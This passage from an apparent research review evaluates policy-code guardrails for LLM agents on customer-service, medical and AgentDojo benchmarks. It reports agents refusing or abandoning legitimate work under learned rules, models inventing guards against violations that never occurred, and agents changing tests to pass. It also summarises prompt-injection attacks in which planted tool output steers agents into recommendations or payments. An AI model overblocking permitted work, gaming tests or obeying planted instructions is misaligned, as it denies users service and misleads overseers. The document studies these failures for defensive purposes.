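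The last column contradicts that description. In the guarded ordinary set, Cedar blocked 82 traces with no attempted write. Several rules also cover reading, including one that forbids any call after a tool error and one that forbids requesting more than 50 records at a time.

The claim of wider coverage is probably partly true, but the block rates don't establish it. The published policy has 39 prohibitions. Labels in the code attribute 19 to the policy document and 20 to Hong and colleagues' own server. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed those 20 from the server to make the comparison fair. They account for a third of the denials that the paper lists by rule (917 of 2,758), and these denials don't show wider coverage because the server already had those rules. The guarded traces probably also include calls that Hong and colleagues' guardrails had already rejected, which Cedar would block again.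 Mondl and colleagues don't say how many of the 88 rules their policy covers.

Other denials depend on details that aren't in the policy document. Under the document, the agent may retrieve only what it needs, and the limit of 50 records is the coders' own estimate. Another rule, transcribed from the server, caused 280 denials by requiring every order's priority to be "stat", the most urgent level. But the document forbids "stat" unless the user asks for it, so the agent can satisfy both rules on a routine order only by leaving the priority out.

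The rule about tool errors caused 346 denials and could do the most damage in live use. Hong and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks with their guardrails than without, and suggest this is because a rejected call returns an error message that helps the agent correct itself. Mondl and colleagues' policy would block the agent's corrected call. If only a successful call can clear the record of the error, the agent could never use a tool again in that session.

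### Whether an agent could satisfy the confirmation rules

Rules 2.4 and 5.1 require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a write. Each rule fired 416 times, apparently counted over all six sets. The totals are equal because the two rules block the same calls whenever session facts are present, so both count the same 416 failures of one check.

An agent can satisfy the check in this benchmark. Hong and colleagues gave their simulated user the patient details needed for authorisation, and comments in the Cedar code describe a tool that displays those details and asks the user to reply "CONFIRM". Six ordinary traces contained a write and were not blocked. Rule 5.1 blocks every unconfirmed write, so the agent must have satisfied the rule in all six.

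Only one of those six is in the guarded set, which is odd, because there the server accepts a write only after the user has confirmed it. Agents may often have tried an unconfirmed write, received an error, and then asked for confirmation. Cedar would be right to deny the first attempt, but the replay counts the whole trace as blocked. The software may also have missed confirmations that took place through a tool, because it searches for a message in which the assistant restates the patient's record number and date of birth, followed by a confirmation in the user's latest message. That would be a failure of faithful observation. Other rules may also have blocked some of the 85 traces, and the published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

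The policy barely distinguished ordinary writes from malicious ones. Across the three tool settings, it blocked 253 of 259 ordinary traces with a write (98%) and all 99 adversarial ones. A policy that denied every write would have produced almost the same figures.

Mondl and colleagues state that they evaluated coverage, not the agent's usefulness, and they warn that policies that are too narrow lead developers to switch protections off. Hong and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much legitimate work a policy could interrupt. Their agent completed 67% of the ordinary tasks in the guarded set, or about 200 of 300. If the replay used those same runs, the 167 blocked traces must include at least 67 in which the agent had completed its task without breaking any of the 23 coded rules. The agent may have broken other rules in some of these runs, but in the rest Cedar would have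 interrupted legitimate work.

### Why a block rate is not accuracy

Let v be the share of traces that contain a violation, r the share of those that the policy blocks (its recall), and f the share of all other traces that it blocks wrongly. The block rate b is then

b = v × r + (1 − v) × f

The replay measured only b, so very different policies could produce the same result. In each of these invented cases for the guarded ordinary set, a different policy blocks 167 of 300 traces.

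| Traces with a violation | Violating traces blocked | Other traces blocked | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 167 | 167 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 250 | 167 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 100 | 60 | 107 | 36% | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 147 | 12% | 100% |

The adversarial block rate has the same weakness, because the agent may make calls that break no rule even when a user is trying to cause a violation.

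To tell these cases apart, someone who knows the written policy but hasn't seen the code would have to label individual calls as allowed or forbidden, given what had happened before each call. The labels would show how many denials were justified and which permitted calls were violations that the engine missed. Labeling blocked calls need not take long, since a random sample of 50 would usually be enough to estimate precision, the share of denials that were justified, to within about 14 percentage points.

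The first denial in each trace is a sensible place to start, since one denial can cause many others. In a test of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail system with rules verified in Lean, the policy denied patient registration in every harmless medical task. Most later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist, and each failure counted as another denial. A replay has the opposite problem, because the trace continues as if the denied call had gone through. The number of denials is also a poor measure of the harm prevented. When the same system replayed unguarded customer-service conversations, most of the calls it would have denied were invalid or out of sequence, and only 33 had run and changed anything.

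When a policy is ambiguous, it can be unclear whether a call should be labeled as permitted. Yu and colleagues had a language model review 109 calls that their rules would have refused in otherwise successful runs, and it labeled 57 of them as permitted. In 48 of these cases, the answer depended on whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes or only the next one. At most 96% of the 109 refusals were correct if it covers only the next change, and at most 52% if it covers them all. The model also made plain mistakes, such as treating bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window, so a person should check at least some of a model's labels.

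*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows how to build a test with such labels in advance. People review its cases, and every forbidden call uses a tool that the agent is generally allowed to use, so recognising the tool isn't enough to spot a violation. For the medical policy, a pair of cases could contain the same write to the same patient's record, once with the user's confirmation and once without. A policy that blocks both writes would have a 100% block rate but be wrong about one of the two cases.

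## Effects on safety and on completed work

A live trial can measure how policy code affects an agent's work, which a replay cannot. In most such trials, researchers give an agent the same tasks with and without policy code. The customer-service agents below had the written policy in their instructions in both conditions, so the comparisons show the effect of adding enforcement to written instructions.

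### FORGE on customer-service tasks

Palumbo and colleagues ran their Datalog engine, FORGE, on τ²-Bench's 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. They wrote the policy code themselves from the benchmark's policy documents. Three models attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer.

| Tasks | Agent model | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | All four attempts succeed, without | All four attempts succeed, with |
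| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Airline | Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
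| Retail | Average | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The airline gain comes almost entirely from tasks on which FORGE intervened. FORGE denied at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Success on those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, it was 84.8% in both conditions.

Gemini's airline result shows how much these figures vary by chance. FORGE blocked nothing in 48 of Gemini's 50 airline tasks, yet the share of those 48 that Gemini completed on all four attempts fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The average retail gain of 1.1 points is much smaller than this drop and could easily be noise.

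Enforcement didn't make the agents more careful in general. Both policies allow only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's code left this rule out. Airline agents broke it in 34.5% of their tool-calling turns without FORGE and 34.0% with it.

### What happens after a denial

FORGE returns a reason with each denial, and often a suggestion, so the agent can correct itself. Palumbo and colleagues also tested this on a team of GPT-4.1 agents that assesses the side effects of drugs. One agent needs a supervisor's approval before it reads drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests. When FORGE was in place, its engine blocked 40 requests, each time with an instruction to register for approval first, and the agents did so and tried again. All 15 runs reached the right answer both with and without FORGE.

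On τ²-Bench, 52 of the 68 airline attempts that included a denial still succeeded, as did 108 of 131 in retail. In some of these, the agent may not have needed to correct anything after the denial. *Reason Less, Verify More* points out that a forbidden change can corrupt the database and make the task fail if the tool accepts it. Blocking the call prevents that failure even if the agent does nothing else.

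*LEANGUARD* directly tested whether explaining a denial helps agents complete tasks, using five Qwen models on 278 airline, retail and telecoms tasks. A model drafted the guard's 45 rules and people corrected them. Without the guard, agents succeeded in 72.7% of attempts. When the guard reported only that a blocked call hadn't run, success fell to 68.9% (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance). When it also gave the violated rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which isn't clearly different from the rate without the guard (p = 0.21).

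Agents that received reasons also repeated fewer blocked calls. They met the missing requirement and completed the call for 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. Those percentages are low partly because many denied actions should never go ahead. The two-point gain in success from giving reasons could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the explanation is plausible, but this trial supports it only weakly. Larger models may make better use of reasons, although the largest one tested, with 27 billion parameters, did worse with reasons than without.

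### Hand-coded guardrails on three benchmarks

Hong and colleagues compared agents with and without guardrails that one of the authors had coded by hand. Each agent attempted each task once in each condition.

| Tasks | Agent model | Runs that broke a coded rule, without guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
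| 50 airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 100 in-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Below 0.01 |
| 300 medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Below 0.01 |

With the guardrails on, no run broke a coded rule, but this was guaranteed because the same code detects violations and blocks them. The in-car benchmark's own policy score, which a language model partly judges, rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

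The airline results are compatible with a sizeable gain or none. GPT-5 completed 35 tasks instead of 34, and GPT-4o completed 24 instead of 18. The medical gain depends on the baseline. An agent that used general web requests instead of separate tools reached 64% without guardrails, and the improvement to 67% could be chance (p = 0.27). Hong and colleagues acknowledge that samples of this size may reveal only large effects. Still, the success rate didn't fall in any of the four comparisons.

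### Rules that a model wrote

Researchers wrote FORGE's customer-service policies and Hong and colleagues' guardrails, and people corrected *LEANGUARD*'s rules. The results show what good policy code can do, but a bank using automatic translation would probably get worse results. When Palumbo and colleagues translated policies automatically for three airline tasks, most of the translated policies did worse than the handwritten one.

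Three trials enforced rules that a model had written. Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with ten attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts without the generated guards and 68.5% with them, and the number of tasks it completed in all ten attempts rose from five to 11. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute the improvement to the guards because nothing else in the system changed, but they give no confidence interval, and 22 tasks is a small sample.

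In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the agent's own model wrote 16 prohibitions from the τ²-Bench airline policy in a single call. The rules passed 32 of 33 handwritten tests. In live use, they refused 33 tool calls and raised the success rate by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26). Ten attempts succeeded without the rules and failed with them, but the rules refused no calls in six of those, so they can have caused at most four of the failures.

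Yu and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, using the same 26-billion-parameter Gemma model to write the rules and to act as the agent. The process wasn't fully automatic, because people had prepared the list of conditions the model could choose from. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, which avoids the circularity in Hong and colleagues' reports of zero violations.

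| Measure | Airline, without rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, without rules | Retail, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Successful attempts | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful attempts with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The confidence interval for the change in success is −1.2 to +18.0 points for airline and −7.9 to +3.5 points for retail. The last row is more informative because it excludes attempts that got full marks despite breaking a rule. The airline gain is clear by that measure, but the retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points and may be zero if one "yes" from a customer can cover several changes.

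Yu and colleagues also enforced 16 handwritten airline rules and found that they did not do significantly better than the compiled ones. This result is encouraging, but all three trials used much the same airline policy, which is only 167 lines long according to *PolicyGuard* (2026). Other policies, such as a bank's handbook, are likely to be longer and less tidy.

### When refusing counts as success

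The airline tasks are a poor test of overblocking. In many of them, the customer asks for something the policy forbids and the right outcome is to leave the booking alone, so a policy that blocked every change would pass those tasks too. When Yu and colleagues repeated their trial with another agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, the rules raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the rules on, the agent made only 28 database changes in 250 attempts, yet 117 attempts succeeded, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change.

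This matters most for ToolGuard, because Zwerdling and colleagues chose the 22 tasks in which the customer's request violates the policy. Their earlier tests suggested that ToolGuard's faulty code is more likely to block permitted requests than to allow forbidden ones, and these 22 tasks would reveal little of that wrongful blocking.

Retail tasks are a better test because the agent usually has to change an order to succeed. The measured effects on these tasks are +1.1 points for FORGE, −2.2 for Yu and colleagues, and −7.9 for *LEANGUARD* with reasons. Part of *LEANGUARD*'s loss may come from one retail rule that is stricter than the benchmark's policy. That rule accounted for 158 of the 1,702 calls *LEANGUARD* stopped across all its tasks, and a fault in how the connecting software handled prices accounted for another 72.

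Policy code also has less to fix in retail. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 32 policy checks already built into the retail tools, while the airline tools leave more to the agent. The paper also warns that gaps in the airline policy can make the benchmark's scoring unreliable, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

### Restricting what may influence an action

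Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether agents obey instructions planted in their tools' output. The GPT-4o agent handled banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool outputs.

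| Defence added to the repeated request | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, finer policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, coarser policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The coarser policy, from an earlier system called FIDES, labels everything the agent has read and blocks any call with consequences once the agent has read untrusted text. The finer policy checks where each argument in a call came from and whether the user asked for that kind of action.

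Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to read a builder's invoice and then pay $200 to an account number the customer typed. The coarser policy blocks the payment once the agent has read the invoice, because an outsider wrote it. The finer policy allows the payment because the customer supplied both the account number and the request to pay. It would deny a payment to an account number that appeared only in the invoice.

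Some values can't come directly from the user. If someone asks the agent to delete their largest file, the agent gets the file's name from a tool's listing, which also names all the other files. The finer policy finds the largest file itself and checks that the agent chose the same one.

The finer policy still lowered completion of harmless tasks by 21 points. A customer who says "pay this invoice" without typing the account number wants the agent to use the number in the document, but a rule against relying on the document blocks the payment. The agent often can't fix this by trying again. It completed only 36 of the 151 harmless runs in which the finer policy denied an action, and 10 of 287 under the coarser policy. In the airline and retail trials, however, about four in five attempts with a denial still succeeded. Those denials often pointed to a step the agent had skipped, such as looking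 up a booking or getting the customer's consent.

Other trials fit this account. Yu and colleagues' rules lowered completion of harmless tasks by 8 points in AgentDojo's banking tasks and by up to 76 points elsewhere in the benchmark. They attribute nearly all of the loss to legitimate tasks in which the agent must act on a name or address it has found by reading. In a separate *LEANGUARD* test, agents could read data but not change it, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion stayed at about 75% on telecoms tasks, which rarely require changes, while the success rate of direct attacks on them fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

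So how much a policy reduces completed work seems to depend on whether legitimate tasks need the actions it forbids. Business rules mostly forbid things the agent was already supposed to avoid, and the tasks are written with those rules in mind. AgentDojo has no written policy, and its designers didn't build the harmless tasks around restrictions on information. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models and tasks also differ. A broad restriction can also have little effect on completed work when normal tasks rarely trigger it. In a small FORGE test, a policy against emailing outsiders after reading both untrusted and secret files stopped all five attacks and didn't affect the one harmless task, an internal email.

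### Attacks that involve no forbidden call

Under the finer policy, AgentDojo counted 43 successful attacks in 4,745 attacked runs. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked every harmful call, but the benchmark counts an attempted call as a success. In the other ten, planted text promoting a hotel led the agent to recommend it in its final answer, without any tool call. If blocked attempts don't count, the attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%.

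When the software didn't repeat the user's request, three more attacks led to a real hotel booking. The user had set a price limit and asked for the best rating, but the policy didn't check either. Another rule could close this gap in the policy.

*LEANGUARD* had the same limit. In the 289 attacks that succeeded despite its read-only policy, it allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

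### Comparisons with prompts and model-based guards

On AgentDojo without FORGE, repeating the user's request, which is only a prompt, cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 79.0% to 83.7%. Policy reminders helped less in tests by Zwerdling and colleagues. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the number of tasks it completed on all ten attempts from 5 to 6, compared with 11 when it used the generated guards.

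*AgentPolicyForge* tested prompts and model-based guards on tasks that tempt an agent to break a policy. Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in over 98% of these tasks when it hadn't seen the policy and in 14.8% when it had. A guard model trained to detect policy violations reduced this to 8.2%. Guards without that training made different trade-offs between catching violations and allowing permitted requests. One based on Phi-4 blocked many permitted requests but did not catch the most violations.

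Yu and colleagues compared their compiled rules with Progent, which uses a model to write rules for each task from the user's request. They tested both on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the same agent model.

| Defence | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
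| Compiled rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent struggled with requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", because rules based on that sentence can't specify the right account. The compiled rules come from a fixed policy that restricts payments to people the user has named or paid before. But Yu and colleagues wrote that policy themselves and revised it after the first version blocked harmless work, so the comparison probably favours their system. The comparison used only 16 tasks, so the difference in harmless work completed could also be due to chance.

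*LEANGUARD* made a similar comparison on τ²-Bench, measuring the share of attempts in which a forbidden call took effect. This was 2.0% with no guard, 1.6% with a model-based guard called ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and 0% with *LEANGUARD*. But *LEANGUARD*'s own rules defined which calls were forbidden, so its rate was guaranteed to be zero.

A guard that reads the whole conversation can apply rules that a check of a tool call's arguments alone can't. *PolicyGuard* finds that 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or an earlier look-up. Engines such as FORGE can also check many of those requirements, so the finding supports giving the policy engine a history as much as it supports using a model.

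### Time and cost

Evaluating policy code takes very little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. The average airline attempt took 70.7 seconds, up from 67.1, and its model fees rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Retail attempts took no longer than before.

Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a denial. The drug-safety agents, which had to register and retry, took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost about 20% more. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.9 seconds with no engine, 7.7 with the finer policy and 10.2 with the coarser one. The finer policy raised the median time by only about 6%, so a minority of runs probably account for most of the extra time.

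Checking each action with a language model takes more time and computation than running compiled rules. Yu and colleagues rebuilt *PolicyGuard*'s method, in which a language model reads the dialogue before every change to the database. This check lengthened the average airline attempt by 74% and added 347 model calls over 250 attempts, while their compiled rules ran in microseconds and added none.

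These figures don't include the work of writing and correcting the policies. FORGE's airline and retail policies each have several dozen rules, and *LEANGUARD*'s three policies total 583 lines of Lean. For a bank that processes a few hundred refunds a day, this policy work could easily cost more than running the engine.

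## Rules learned from incidents and approvals

Policy code needs revision after launch because tools, customers and agents change. By then the bank has evidence it lacked when it first translated its document, such as incidents, denials, complaints and supervisors' decisions. Software can quickly turn this evidence into new rules. Repeated revisions can make the policy safer, more obstructive or more permissive, depending mostly on which mistakes leave a record and which changes the process allows.

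### Why one-way revision drifts

Suppose a fraudster gets the bank's agent to pay back a $900 charge in two refunds of $450, each too small to need a supervisor's approval. The bank could respond with any of these prohibitions:

- no refund that brings the total for one charge above $500 without approval
- no refund above $400 without approval
- no refunds at all

Each of these rules would have prevented the loss, so checking only whether the incident could happen again doesn't distinguish between them. But the $400 limit would also delay honest customers, and a ban would deny refunds to all of them.

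Under deny-overrides, a new prohibition can only change the permit set in one direction. Let P be the permit set before the change and G the set of requests that the new prohibition matches. The new permit set is

P′ = P \ G

which can't contain anything that P didn't. If I is again the set of requests that the author means to allow, over-permission (P \ I) can only shrink or stay the same, and overblocking (I \ P) can only grow or stay the same. This is true of any number of new prohibitions, however well or badly someone writes them.

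A bank that learns only from incidents keeps adding prohibitions and never finds a reason to remove one. An incident reveals that the code allowed something it shouldn't have. A wrongly blocked refund causes no loss for anyone to investigate, and its log entry looks like a correct denial. Incidents become rarer as prohibitions accumulate, so the process seems to be working even if it turns away more and more honest customers. Prohibitions can also cause harm, as when a rule stops the agent from sending a fraud warning and the customer loses money.

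Learning only from approvals has the opposite effect. Suppose that whenever a supervisor approves a request the policy would have blocked, software adds a permit for similar requests. If B is the set of requests that the new permit matches and F the set that existing prohibitions match, then

P′ = P ∪ (B \ F)

which always contains everything in P. Overblocking can only fall and over-permission can only rise. A supervisor's refusal changes nothing, since the policy already blocks the request. If a supervisor approves one bad request by mistake, the new permit may let through many similar ones, and no later approval will remove it.

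If a bank adds prohibitions after incidents and permits after approvals, the permits won't offset the overblocking from the incident rules, because a permit can't undo a prohibition. For example, the refund rule is a prohibition, so no permit could let a $600 refund through without approval, even if supervisors had approved a hundred of them. The bank would have to narrow the prohibition, perhaps by raising the limit. Narrowing a prohibition, like adding a permit, can only enlarge the permit set.

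### How small errors add up

Suppose the bank adds 50 prohibitions over a few years, each of which wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls. If the rules err independently, a legitimate call gets past all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Together the rules block

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39% of legitimate calls. The total depends on how much the rules overlap:

| Number of rules | All block the same 1% | Independent errors | No overlap |
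| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

Rules that come from similar incidents probably overlap a good deal, so 39% is more of a warning than a forecast.

Testing each rule separately could easily miss the problem. A rule that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls has a 61% chance of blocking none of 50 legitimate test calls. If the bank ran all 50 rules together on the same calls, it would block about 20 of the calls.

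The same calculation applies to permits. If 50 permits each let through an independent 1% of forbidden requests, the policy allows about 39% of forbidden requests.

### Editing rules in both directions

A process that can both tighten and loosen rules has no built-in direction. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, describe a tool that revises safety rules written by experts in AgentSpec's format. It needs a set of traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a command deletes files or whether a robot is near a hazard. All the rules are prohibitions, and AutoSpec can edit them in four ways:

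| Edit | Effect on the prohibition | Effect on the permit set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a condition | Applies in fewer cases | Can only grow |
| Add an exception | Applies in fewer cases | Can only grow |
| Remove a condition | Applies in more cases | Can only shrink |
| Add a branch | A further prohibition covers new cases | Can only shrink |

In the paper's example, a rule initially flags every script that makes a network call. It wrongly flags safe scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials, because that script reaches the network through another program, so AutoSpec adds a branch for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host.

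AutoSpec finds these edits with inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. It looks for the smallest combination of conditions that is true of the missed unsafe traces and false of the wrongly flagged safe ones. AutoSpec tests the resulting edits on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It repeats this until no edit raises the score, the score reaches a target, or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

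Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on agents that run code and on simulated household robots.

| Domain | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe traces missed | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution | Experts' | 31 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.974 |
| Code execution | After AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Household robots | Experts' | 0 | 35 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Household robots | After AutoSpec | 4 | 3 | 0.925 | 0.942 |

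AutoSpec loosened the experts' code rules because they were too strict and tightened their robot rules because they were too lenient. Tightening the robot rules introduced four false alarms.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The paper describes them as results on traces that AutoSpec hadn't seen, but the robot figures cover all 52 unsafe robot traces in the dataset. The code figures imply 38 unsafe traces for the experts' rules and 48 for the revised ones, so the 31 and the 2 probably come from different sets. That difference can't explain the whole improvement, because catching ten more unsafe traces would have raised the experts' precision only to about 0.60.

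In a separate, cleaner test, AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. The F1 score was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. In the robot test, one alarm in five was false, and the rules missed about one unsafe trace in nine.

The dataset has only 291 traces, and a model wrote the 100 safe code examples, under instructions to imitate the unsafe categories without triggering the security conditions. AutoSpec builds its rules from such conditions, so these examples may be easier to separate from unsafe ones than real traffic would be. They weren't trivially safe, though, since the experts' rules flagged 31 of them.

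Ma and colleagues expect labels to come from users who approve or reject an agent's calls. But a call that the engine blocks outright never reaches a user. The bank would also need someone to label a sample of blocked calls, to keep AutoSpec from learning mostly about calls that the current rules allow.

### Guards against violations that never happened

A model that revises rules may even propose a prohibition when nothing has gone wrong. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple board game. The researchers showed models the records of 12 games, with every move tagged legal or illegal, and a menu of four guards. One guard blocked "a special-rule violation". The only move it could stop was illegal castling, which never happens in this game unless the researchers insert it. Five models chose guards in 12 runs each.

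| Records shown to the model | Runs that chose the castling guard |
| --- | --- |
| A real castling violation | 60 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a harmless pattern | 15 of 60 |

Some games used the same square more than once, which was harmless. One model justified the guard by citing a rule "that a cell cannot be played twice", but the game has no such rule.

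The 25% average is a poor guide to what any particular model will do, because results varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 chose the guard in 11 of its 12 runs, Qwen3.7-Max in three and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one, while the other two models never did. In a later test of three more models, only the weakest chose it, in two of 12 runs.

Three changes each eliminated the mistake. Replacing the original instructions' description of the records as "failing games" with a neutral one brought the count to 0 of 60, as did adding a sentence stating that the tags covered every rule of the game. Using patterns that don't resemble a familiar game rule, such as moves along a diagonal, produced no mistakes in 180 runs. A bank that asks a model "what went wrong in these sessions?" assumes, as the original instructions did, that something went wrong, even if nothing did.

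It is unclear how far the result extends beyond board games. In a version with security defences, models at first chose defences in 59 of 60 runs on supposedly attack-free data, but Wang and colleagues then found attacks in some of the data. After they fixed this and another flaw, models chose defences in 12 of 60 runs with harmless security words and 9 of 60 with ordinary words, a difference that could easily be chance.

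### Which acceptance test keeps a useless guard out

Wang and colleagues also ran the models in a loop of four rounds. In each round the model could add guards but not remove them, and software decided whether to accept the additions. The software scored a set of guards by the share of games with no remaining violation. When all 12 games are legal, the score is 12 out of 12 with or without a useless guard, so removing the guard would not improve it.

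| Acceptance test | Games | Runs with the useless guard after four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score doesn't fall | All legal | 11 of 60 |
| The score rises | Some real violations | 2 of 60 |
| The guard stops a confirmed violation that the model cites | Some real violations | 0 of 60 |

Under the loosest test, the number of runs with the guard rose from one after the first round to 11 after the fourth. If each round adds the guard with probability q, the chance of having it after k rounds is

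1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Wang and colleagues measured q at 5%, which compounds to 19% after four rounds and 64% after 20. Two models account for ten of the 11 cases, so the 64% figure is probably too high for most models and too low for a few.

Requiring a higher score excluded the useless guard when a model proposed it alone. But in two runs the model proposed it together with two useful guards, and the score rose from 8 to 12, so the software accepted all three. A bank should therefore test each new rule separately as well as the whole policy. The strictest test kept out the useless guard and accepted the useful ones in all 60 runs.

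Letting the model delete guards helps only if it has accurate information about what each guard achieves. In a related experiment, models with an accurate record removed a useless guard 94% of the time. When the record wrongly showed that a useful guard achieved nothing, they removed that guard 96% of the time.

The useless guard never blocked a legal move, so it only added clutter. Real policy code could do more harm, because the model writes the conditions itself. A rule that actually stopped players from using a square twice would have blocked legal moves. In a bank, the equivalent might be a rule against two transfers to the same person in one day.

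Requiring a confirmed violation can establish that a problem exists, but not that the proposed rule is narrow enough. A ban on all refunds would pass this test, because the $900 fraud was a real incident and the ban would stop it.

### Learning only from failures

Exceptions are one way to keep a rule narrow. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Each rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, what to do instead and at which stage of the work. Many also have an "unless" clause. For example, when a test has revealed a bug in a program, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.

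Dai and Wang also let a general rule absorb a specific one only if the general rule covered the same cases, restricted no additional legitimate work, and kept the specific rule's exceptions. They then ran an agent on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
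| Completed all legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Success on every criterion | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Harmful behaviour fell and overblocking rose, as expected when rules come only from failures. The drop in completed legitimate work could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −17 to +3 points), but the rise in refusals is clear. The "unless" clauses may have limited this increase, although Dai and Wang didn't test the rules without them.

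These rules are instructions that the agent reads, so it could overreact to one or ignore it. In some of the refusals, the agent rightly rejected one step and then gave up on the rest of the task. Policy code that blocks a single call might make such refusals less common. Every test task contained a step designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the trial can't measure how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work.

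In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), agents write rules after their own incidents. After certain tool calls, the agent's model checks whether something has gone wrong, using descriptions the researchers wrote. If it has, the agent tries to repair the damage, ends the task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. The researchers ran a sample of risky tasks through three rounds, starting with no learned rules.

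| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Learned rules at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 100 | 54, 6, 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67, 5, 2 | 11 |
| Computer use | 50 | 8, 1, 0 | 6 |

The number of rules stopped growing after the second round, which suggests that a process like this needn't produce 50 overlapping prohibitions. But the tasks stayed the same, so few new kinds of incident could occur. Even a single rule, such as a ban on all refunds, can also block a lot of legitimate work.

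Xiao and colleagues report no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but that test covered only incident detection, which relied on the handwritten descriptions. It didn't measure whether the learned rules blocked safe plans. The three rounds contained only risky tasks, so incidents would have fallen just as much if the rules had also blocked most legitimate work.

AIR can refine an existing rule instead of adding a new one, but only after another incident. It may broaden a rule that missed something, but a rule that blocks too much never triggers a revision.

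### Waiting for more evidence

A process can also require several reports before a new rule takes effect. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a model-based guard that allows or refuses requests. Users report when the guard wrongly allows or refuses a request, and another model turns the reports into general written policies, such as one saying that professionals in confidential roles may still share public information.

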